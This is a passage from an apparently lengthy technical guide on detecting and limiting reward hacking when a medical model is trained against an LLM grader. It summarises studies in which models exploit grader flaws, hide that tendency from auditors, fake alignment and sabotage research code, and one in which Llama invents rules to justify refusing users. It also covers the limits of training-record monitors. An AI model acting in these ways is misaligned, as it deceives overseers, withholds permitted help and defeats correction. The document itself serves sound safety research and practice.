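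Their training objective balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the two have equal weight and training reaches the best balance exactly, each round squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose the small model gives the wrong dose 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The share of wrong doses rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the right dose had started at 60%, its share would have risen in the same way. Self-grading of this kind can therefore raise average accuracy when a model is usually right, while making its most common mistakes permanent.

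Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers carries the same risk. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that such training drives the most common answer towards certainty, even when it is wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward jumped during prolonged training while accuracy on new questions collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B answered "0" to unrelated science problems. Its working contained the correct results, but it was guaranteed a perfect reward if it always ended with the same answer. Such training sometimes works, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

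An outside check can prevent the decline, but the result depends on who does the checking. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that repeatedly train on their own outputs after a person or a better model has removed the bad ones. They began with an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on filtered outputs, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on the full set of 60,000. Without filtering, its digits deteriorated badly.

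Yi and colleagues also analysed the process mathematically, using linear regression and a verifier that accepts outputs close enough to its own estimate. Filtering reduces random variation, so the model can improve at first, but repeated rounds pull it towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the right dose is 100 mg, the small model's answers centre on 85 mg and the verifier's estimate is 110 mg. The model's average rises towards 110 mg and passes the right dose on the way, so its advice improves for several rounds and then gets worse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the average moves but not where it ends up.

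The theory covers accepting and rejecting data rather than GRPO, but it suggests when errors will cancel out. Random errors tend to cancel over many rounds, as they do within one run. With a fixed outside grader, a consistent bias remains, but the grader's own bias limits how large it can get. When every new model becomes the next grader, there may be no such limit. Suppose each round adds one percentage point of new error and passes on 80% of the existing error. The total will approach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five points. If each round passes on all of the existing error, the total reaches ten points after ten rounds and keeps growing.

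Evidence on how much a model passes on is limited. Li and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on a larger model's answers, then used it to write training data for a fresh copy of Mistral-7B. Leakage was 19.3% to 22.3%, compared with 23.6% for direct training, so the larger model's preferences survived the extra generation almost intact. But *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) found the opposite with models that rank items. A model trained on one grader's labels scored 0.577, and a simpler model trained to imitate it scored 0.771, when a different grader evaluated both. The paper suggests that the simpler model could not reproduce the first grader's quirks.

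A medical team that reuses its trained model as a grader should bring in outside information every round, such as new guidelines and expert labels. This information could correct a mistake the model inherited, whereas more of the model's own grades would probably repeat it.

### Does exploiting a grader change other behaviour?

A model that exploits one mistake might learn only that particular trick, or it might learn to do whatever graders reward. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this at Anthropic in 2025. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate and lower marks to responses that recommend seeing a doctor. They then proceeded in three steps:

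1. They continued training a language model on artificial articles, memos and other documents that described all 52 mistakes as real.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning. They removed examples in which it could have exploited any of the other five.
3. They tested it on ordinary requests, and on prompts that included a news article about a completely new mistake.

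Reading about the mistakes hardly changed the model's behaviour. After the training in step 2, however, it also exploited the five mistakes that the researchers had held back and new ones it had only just read about. The model had learned a general tendency to do what it expected reward models to favour, as well as the particular habits that earned it reward.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal this tendency, then asked four teams to investigate it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model and its training data identified the problem, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

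The experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, but not how often it happens. The researchers told the model about the mistakes explicitly, which would not happen in a normal training run. Models trained normally may still learn similar information, because published research describes graders' weaknesses in detail.

Later in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments, where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code. Standard safety training on chat prompts made the model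 behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent.

Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour:

- Preventing the model from cheating in the first place.
- Using a greater variety of prompts in safety training.
- Telling the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. The researchers call this inoculation prompting.

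The success of the third measure suggests that the harm came from the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden. The medical team's most likely problem, however, is answers that omit the maximum dose, which earn undeserved credit without looking like cheating. Nobody has shown that learning to write such answers makes a model malicious. Llama 3.1 8B came closer to deliberate deception when it invented rules to justify refusing users' requests, although those experiments did not test whether its behaviour changed elsewhere. A team that finds this kind of manipulation should discard the affected version of the model instead of correcting the grader and training that version further.

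### Can hidden traits pass through scores alone?

Models can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model instructed to love a particular animal could pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result with Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is fragile, though, because according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it depends on how many parameters the LoRA method adds.

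In those experiments, the second model trained on text that the first had written. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found a similar effect when smaller models trained on ordinary task data that a larger model had labelled. The smaller models picked up the larger model's social and religious leanings, even though the data contained no questions about opinions. A grader contributes only scores, which carry far less information than text.

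In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a grader's scores can be enough to pass its preferences to the model being trained. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B to write invented words or lists of numbers. The grader was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the log-probability it assigned to the text. A matching run used a grader that preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the trained model's preference shifted towards its own grader's animal. In two of the experiments, they removed only the difference between the two graders' scores, and the effect disappeared.

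The shifts were tiny. A fairly typical shift changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs, and the trained models' actual answers rarely changed. Graders that preferred rude or harsh answers also shifted Qwen's descriptions of its own manner toward rudeness or harshness, by about one percentage point at most. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the grader was a different model, either from another family or with 8 billion parameters.

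A grader's choices between pairs of outputs can also pass on its traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences, then had a copy of it that favoured a particular animal choose between them. Training on those choices passed on the preference for that animal, and in some cases a second round made it stronger. The choices again came from log-probabilities, and the researchers did only preliminary work with graders that write their verdicts.

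Using a different model as the grader may not protect against someone who selects the data deliberately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers chose pairs of ordinary-looking responses for matching a hidden instruction. Training on those pairs produced the instructed behaviour even in other kinds of model.

Hidden traits can therefore pass through scores alone, but the evidence comes from very small models and scores based on log-probabilities. It does not yet show that a larger grader from another family can pass them on through written marks. For the medical team, an outdated guideline is a far more likely source of inherited error than a grader's hidden preferences.

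## Running the training with few expert checks

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training records can reliably find the grader's mistakes, even if the software logs every output, verdict and update. The team therefore needs information from outside the training loop, and with only a few hundred expert labels it has to choose carefully where to get it.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

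The proof makes these assumptions:

- The grader never changes, and it either accepts or rejects each output.
- It accepts every correct output, so its only mistakes are false positives.
- Training uses the grader's verdicts and no other information about which outputs are correct.
- Any of the accepted outputs could turn out to be wrong.

The record itself can be as detailed as the team likes. It may include the model's parameters, its probabilities and every gradient.

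Suppose the grader accepts answers that recommend drug A and answers that recommend drug B for the same condition. In one possible world, both drugs are suitable. In another, a new guideline has made A unsafe. The argument compares training in these two worlds:

1. Both runs start from the same model, with the same questions and the same random choices, so the model writes the same first batch.
2. The grader's verdicts don't depend on the guideline, so they are the same in both worlds, and so is the update.
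3. The second batch is therefore the same too, and so on to the end of training. The two records are identical.
4. A monitor that reads only the record reaches the same conclusion in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first world. If it stays silent, it misses the errors in the second.

A monitor that flags runs at random does no better. If it catches 90% of runs with accepted errors, it also falsely flags 90% of the matching runs without them.

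Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't identify them from the record alone. Imagine a third world in which B is unsafe and A is suitable. The record is again the same, so any guess about which answers are wrong must fail in either the second world or the third. An update that makes wrong answers rarer in one of these worlds makes right answers rarer in the other, so no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without risking the correct answers. More verdicts from the same grader don't help, and neither does allowing the grader to make false negatives.

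The proof shows that a monitor's success can't be guaranteed, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. Someone who has read the new guideline can immediately tell the worlds apart.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues also propose a way to feed audits back into training. After each GRPO step, the method does the following:

1. It selects some of the accepted outputs at random, and an auditor marks each as correct or wrong.
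2. From the wrong ones, it estimates the direction in which the parameters would move to make accepted errors more common.
3. It removes the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate, then moves the parameters the opposite way.

Correct and wrong answers often have much in common, so training directly against the wrong ones can make the correct ones rarer too. Step 3 is meant to prevent this. If the acceptance rate holds steady while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common, provided the grader accepts every correct answer.

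The experiment used a toy task. Qwen2-0.5B had to convert six digits into twelve by fixed rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Training lasted 20 rounds and produced 320 outputs. The results after training are averages of five runs:

| Training | Checker accepts | Fully correct |
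|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, every accepted output audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without step 3's adjustment, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The adjustment in step 3 made no difference to the final accuracy, but the model reached that accuracy sooner with it. When all accepted outputs were audited, the model was 85.0% correct after five rounds with the adjustment and 65.6% without it.

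This was an easy case because a program supplied perfect labels and the model had one obvious shortcut. The audits also covered more than a fifth of all outputs. At that share, the medical team's 76,800 outputs would need about 17,000 audits, or more than 4,000 hours of doctors' time. A larger run might need a smaller share, but nobody has tested this. If the team audited one accepted output in a hundred, it would have to count each error found as a hundred, so a few unlucky selections could push the model in the wrong direction. The team will get more from its audits by using them to decide when to stop training and what to fix.

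### A second grader and saved checkpoints

Before the run starts, the team should set aside 300 questions that it never trains on and choose a second grader from a different model family. The second grader must never supply reward. It should mark the answers to the 300 questions against the rubric to find criteria that the training grader wrongly credits. It should also compare those answers with the untrained model's, without the rubric, to find faults that the rubric leaves out.

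Saving the model every 20 steps gives 15 checkpoints in a 300-step run. Each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, so all 15 fit on an ordinary disk. Marking 300 answers at every checkpoint requires 4,500 grades, which would cost about $30 at the price of the GPT-4o judgements in *ThReadMed-QA*. The comparisons cost extra, but the team can run them at only every third checkpoint.

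Checkpoints need to be close together because exploitation can spread quickly once it starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly it spreads by building a known weakness into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B as the grader, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output had a chosen feature, which was a set of particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a fixed layout. They tested each feature on a set of general instructions and on HealthBench.

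The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. In five of those six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because the small model had difficulty producing it. In three runs, exploitation began only after step 300, so a 300-step run without exploitation doesn't show that a longer one would be safe.

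Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs where the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and after step 300 in the three where it was more common in bad answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. Lists of cautions often accompany good medical answers, so the team should do its first audit early.

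### Warning signs in the outputs

The team can plot average answer length without using expert time. In the science runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers became 2.4 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 1.6 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. Longer answers may be more complete, so growth is a reason to read some of them, not to stop training. A sharp fall in length is also a reason to read some answers, because the model in *Copying Is Not Grounding* wrote much shorter answers as it learned to copy its sources.

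A sudden jump in reward after slow growth is more worrying, as the manipulated grades in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* showed. The team should then read some outputs immediately.

At each checkpoint, the team should also list the criteria that the grader credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, then check a random 30 against the answers. This rarely requires a doctor, because most of the wrong credits in the rubric experiments went to answers that left out part of a requirement or never stated it. Anyone can see, for example, whether an answer gives a maximum dose for both painkillers. The team needs a doctor only to judge whether a dose is right when the rubric doesn't give the correct dose.

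Comparing early outputs with late ones makes gradual changes easier to notice. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this. It reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from different stages of training, proposes a shortcut that the model may have learned, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it began. The agent found the shortcut in all six runs, and its best version located the starting point with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, even though one had access to the scores.

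All six runs contained a shortcut, so the comparison gives no false alarm rate. The shortcuts also involved wording and layout, which stand out when someone compares early and late answers. An outdated dose in a well-written answer would not stand out this way.

A general benchmark is a poor substitute for these checks. The model that learned to add blessings to its health answers scored about the same on Arena-Hard as a model trained without the bonus (10.7 against 10.6), but lower on HealthBench (43.2 against 47.4). The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 42.8.

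### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop once the second grader's score has failed to improve at three checkpoints in a row, then go back to the best one. The benefit may be small. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward instead of the best one lowered the reference panel's score by 0.45% to 1.81%, depending on the size of the trained model. But on HealthBench, training too long lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by more.

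Stopping early helps only if the model improves first. Moya and colleagues simulated training runs that began with different shares of wrong answers among the accepted ones. At 10%, correctness and acceptance rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell while acceptance kept climbing. At 50%, correctness fell throughout, so the untrained model was best. A team that finds in its first audit that about half of the highly graded answers are wrong should fix the grader or the rubric before continuing.

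### The self-internalization gap

The *self-internalization gap*, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces, is a way of choosing a stopping point without a second grader. Like *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, it uses the better answers that a model writes when it can see the rubric, and it measures how closely the model's ordinary behaviour has come to resemble them. At each checkpoint:

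1. The model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view.
2. The software calculates the average log-probability per token that the same model assigns to each answer, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
3. The gap is the second figure minus the first, averaged over all the answers.

Suppose the average is −0.7 with the rubric and −1.0 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. If the gap later narrows to −0.1, the figure rises to 90%, and the model has largely learned to write as if the rubric were there.

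Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing and the panel's score stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end. In every run, the gap and the panel's score reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%.

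The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse. The researchers checked the two runs with GPT-4o-mini, where the panel's average score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, always well above its scores for the model's ordinary answers. Length doesn't explain the result either, because answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. However, each set-up was run only once.

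This success doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues. The gap depends only on the model, the questions and the rubrics, so it would have the same value whichever accepted answers were wrong. The gap is useful when answers written with the rubric in view are good, which is an assumption about the task. The researchers needed an outside source of judgement, the panel, to confirm that assumption. If the medical team's rubric contained an outdated dose, the gap would close as the model learned that dose.

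The same limitation appeared in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where the gap kept improving to the end, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The gap can therefore show when the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

Measuring it also takes more compute than one might expect. It requires no calls to another model, but 3,000 answers at each of 15 checkpoints add up to 45,000, more than half as many as the training run itself produces. Measuring it at every third checkpoint would be enough for a small team.

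### Limits on what the model can learn

A team can also try to make exploitation less likely from the start. The oldest method is a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For an idealised form of training that starts at the original model, Moya and colleagues show that

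KL divergence ≤ (1 − starting acceptance rate) ÷ weight of the penalty

change in the share of outputs that are accepted errors ≤ √(KL divergence ÷ 2)

Suppose the grader accepts 40% of outputs at the start, and the team wants to guarantee that accepted errors grow by no more than 10 percentage points. The divergence must stay below 0.02, which requires a penalty weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30. The runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a weight of 0.01, and exploitation still grew. The set-ups differ, but a penalty strong enough to give a useful guarantee would probably prevent the model from learning much.

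The penalty also limits how far the model moves in any direction. If training has made a correct answer more likely, the penalty pushes its probability back toward the original value.

*Gradient regularization* takes a different approach. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. For example, a wrong answer may get a high mark only when it has a particular kind of formatting. Their method avoids such peaks by maximising

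average reward − strength × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient is large where small changes to the model's parameters change the reward a lot. To estimate the extra term, the software calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly and calculates it again. In one set of mathematics experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

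The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on primary-school mathematics. The reward came either from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could see the right answer, or from a fixed rule. The table gives the models' true accuracy afterwards:

| Method | 0.5B model, model grader | 1.5B model, model grader | 0.5B model, fixed rule | 1.5B model, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
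| No limit | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty or gradient regularization, the larger model learned to exploit the grader and lost almost all its ability. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, but it limited the smaller model's improvement when the reward was reliable. Gradient regularization did best in every comparison. The grader was tiny and easily fooled, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a strong grader.

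The size of the gradient also rose as exploitation began, and most training software already records it, so the medical team can use it as another warning sign. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour mistakes that the grader accepts over a wide range of answers, and that the gradient would then be falsely reassuring. Outdated advice is likely to be such a mistake, since the grader accepts it however the model words it. The theory behind the method also assumes that similar answers have similar true quality, which is false when two answers differ only by an extra zero in a dose.

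**Length penalties.** A length penalty is worth including from the start, because the one Liu and colleagues tested halved the length of medical answers without lowering their score. A simple cap is weaker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* limited answers to 2,000 tokens, but they still almost tripled in length in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. Neither measure stops shortcuts that shorten answers, and a length penalty would have encouraged the copying in *Copying Is Not Grounding*.

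**Blocking known flaws.** A program can give zero reward to outputs with a recognisable flaw, or a rubric can penalise them. This works for that flaw, but the model may soon start producing another, as it did in both runs where Lyu and colleagues tried this. Warning the grader about a flaw failed altogether in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*. Dropping outputs on which two graders disagree doesn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance, but it misses every mistake that the graders share.

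A small team could reasonably combine a length penalty, a few fixed rules, and either a mild KL penalty or gradient regularization. It would still need doctors to read some of the outputs.

### How to spend 600 expert labels

Suppose the medical team can afford 600 labels. It could divide them as follows:

| When | Expert labels | Question for the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | Is this output from the untrained model acceptable? |
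| At steps 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 | 50 each time | Is this highly graded output acceptable? |
| After training | 150 comparisons | Which answer is better, and could either cause harm? |

The first 200 labels are used for a shorter version of the grader test. At 15 minutes for a label and 30 for a comparison, the whole plan takes about 190 hours, which costs between $7,000 and $34,000 at the advertised rates for medical work. Saving all 600 labels for the end could give the team a more precise final result, but it would then learn about a failure only after paying for the whole run.

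**Audits during training.** The 50 outputs should be a random sample of those that scored above a fixed threshold, such as 0.7, because the training record doesn't show what share of these are wrong. Training can continue while the doctors review them, since the team can return to a saved checkpoint.

Even a perfect audit leaves room for error. If 6% of the highly graded outputs were wrong, 50 random audits would still find no errors about one time in 22 (0.94 to the power of 50 is 4.5%). A clean audit therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below about 6%, but nothing stronger. Rare errors are easy to miss:

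| Wrong among highly graded outputs | Chance that 50 audits find at least one | Chance that 250 audits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% | 99% |
| 6% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that the error rate stays the same at all five checkpoints, and training may well change it.

The doctors will find some errors in every audit, and the team will want to know whether errors are becoming more common. Suppose the doctors reject 5 of 50 outputs at step 60 and 12 of 50 at step 120. The increase is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The team should then read more outputs from step 120, starting with those on which the two graders disagree. A third audit with an even higher count would be a good reason to stop training.

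The team uses the last 150 labels to compare the trained model with the untrained one, on questions it has never used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. Each doctor sees one answer from each model, in random order and without the models' names. The blinding is imperfect if one model's answers are much longer, which is another reason to control length during training.

With 150 comparisons, the margin is about 8 points:

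1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 150) = 0.08

If the doctors prefer the trained model in 60% of the 150 comparisons, the true figure is probably between 52% and 68%, so the model has improved. With a result of 55%, it could have become slightly worse. Leaving ties aside, the trained model needs to win at least 88 comparisons to show a clear improvement. In the medical rubric experiment, the panel preferred the untrained model on more than three quarters of prompts. If doctors agreed with the panel, 150 comparisons would be enough to catch a failure like that.

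The doctors should separately mark any answer that could cause harm, because a model can win most comparisons and still give dangerous advice more often. If they find no harmful answers among the trained model's 150, the true rate could still be as high as 2%.

### Accepting, retraining or abandoning the model

The team should write down its criteria before it sees the results. It could accept the trained model if all of the following hold:

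- The doctors prefer it in at least 88 of the 150 comparisons.
- They find no more harmful answers from it than from the untrained model, including on doses and emergencies.
- The share of highly graded outputs that they reject has not risen over the last three audits.
- The second grader, judging without the rubric, also prefers the trained model.

Retraining makes sense when the doctors can name the fault and the team can change the reward to discourage it. For example, if answers have started to leave out maximum doses, the team can split the criterion in two and restart from a checkpoint before the omission spread, since a model restarted from the latest checkpoint would already have the habit. The new run needs its own audits and a final comparison on new questions, which together take another 400 labels. The old labels are still useful because they apply to the outputs whichever grader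 is used. The team can test a revised rubric or a new grader on the 450 outputs that doctors have already marked, including 250 from the training run.

The team should abandon the model if it has learned to manipulate the grader, or if doctors still prefer the untrained version after one round of repairs. A preference rate close to 50% also counts against the trained model if it is slower or wordier, since doctors like the untrained one about as much.

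Sometimes the fault lies with the grader, which may have been good enough for the untrained model but not for the improved one. The team should consider replacing it in any of these cases:

- The doctors reject more of the highly graded outputs at each audit while the reward keeps rising.
- The second grader rejects a growing share of newly credited criteria, as the reference panel did when GPT-4o-mini was the training grader.
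- The grader gives nearly all the answers to a question the same mark, although doctors can easily rank them.
- The grader marks down answers that doctors consider correct, because the trained model has learned something the grader doesn't know.

A stronger grader won't help if the doctors object to things the rubric doesn't cover, such as long-windedness or irrelevant advice. In that case the team should keep the grader and rewrite the rubric.
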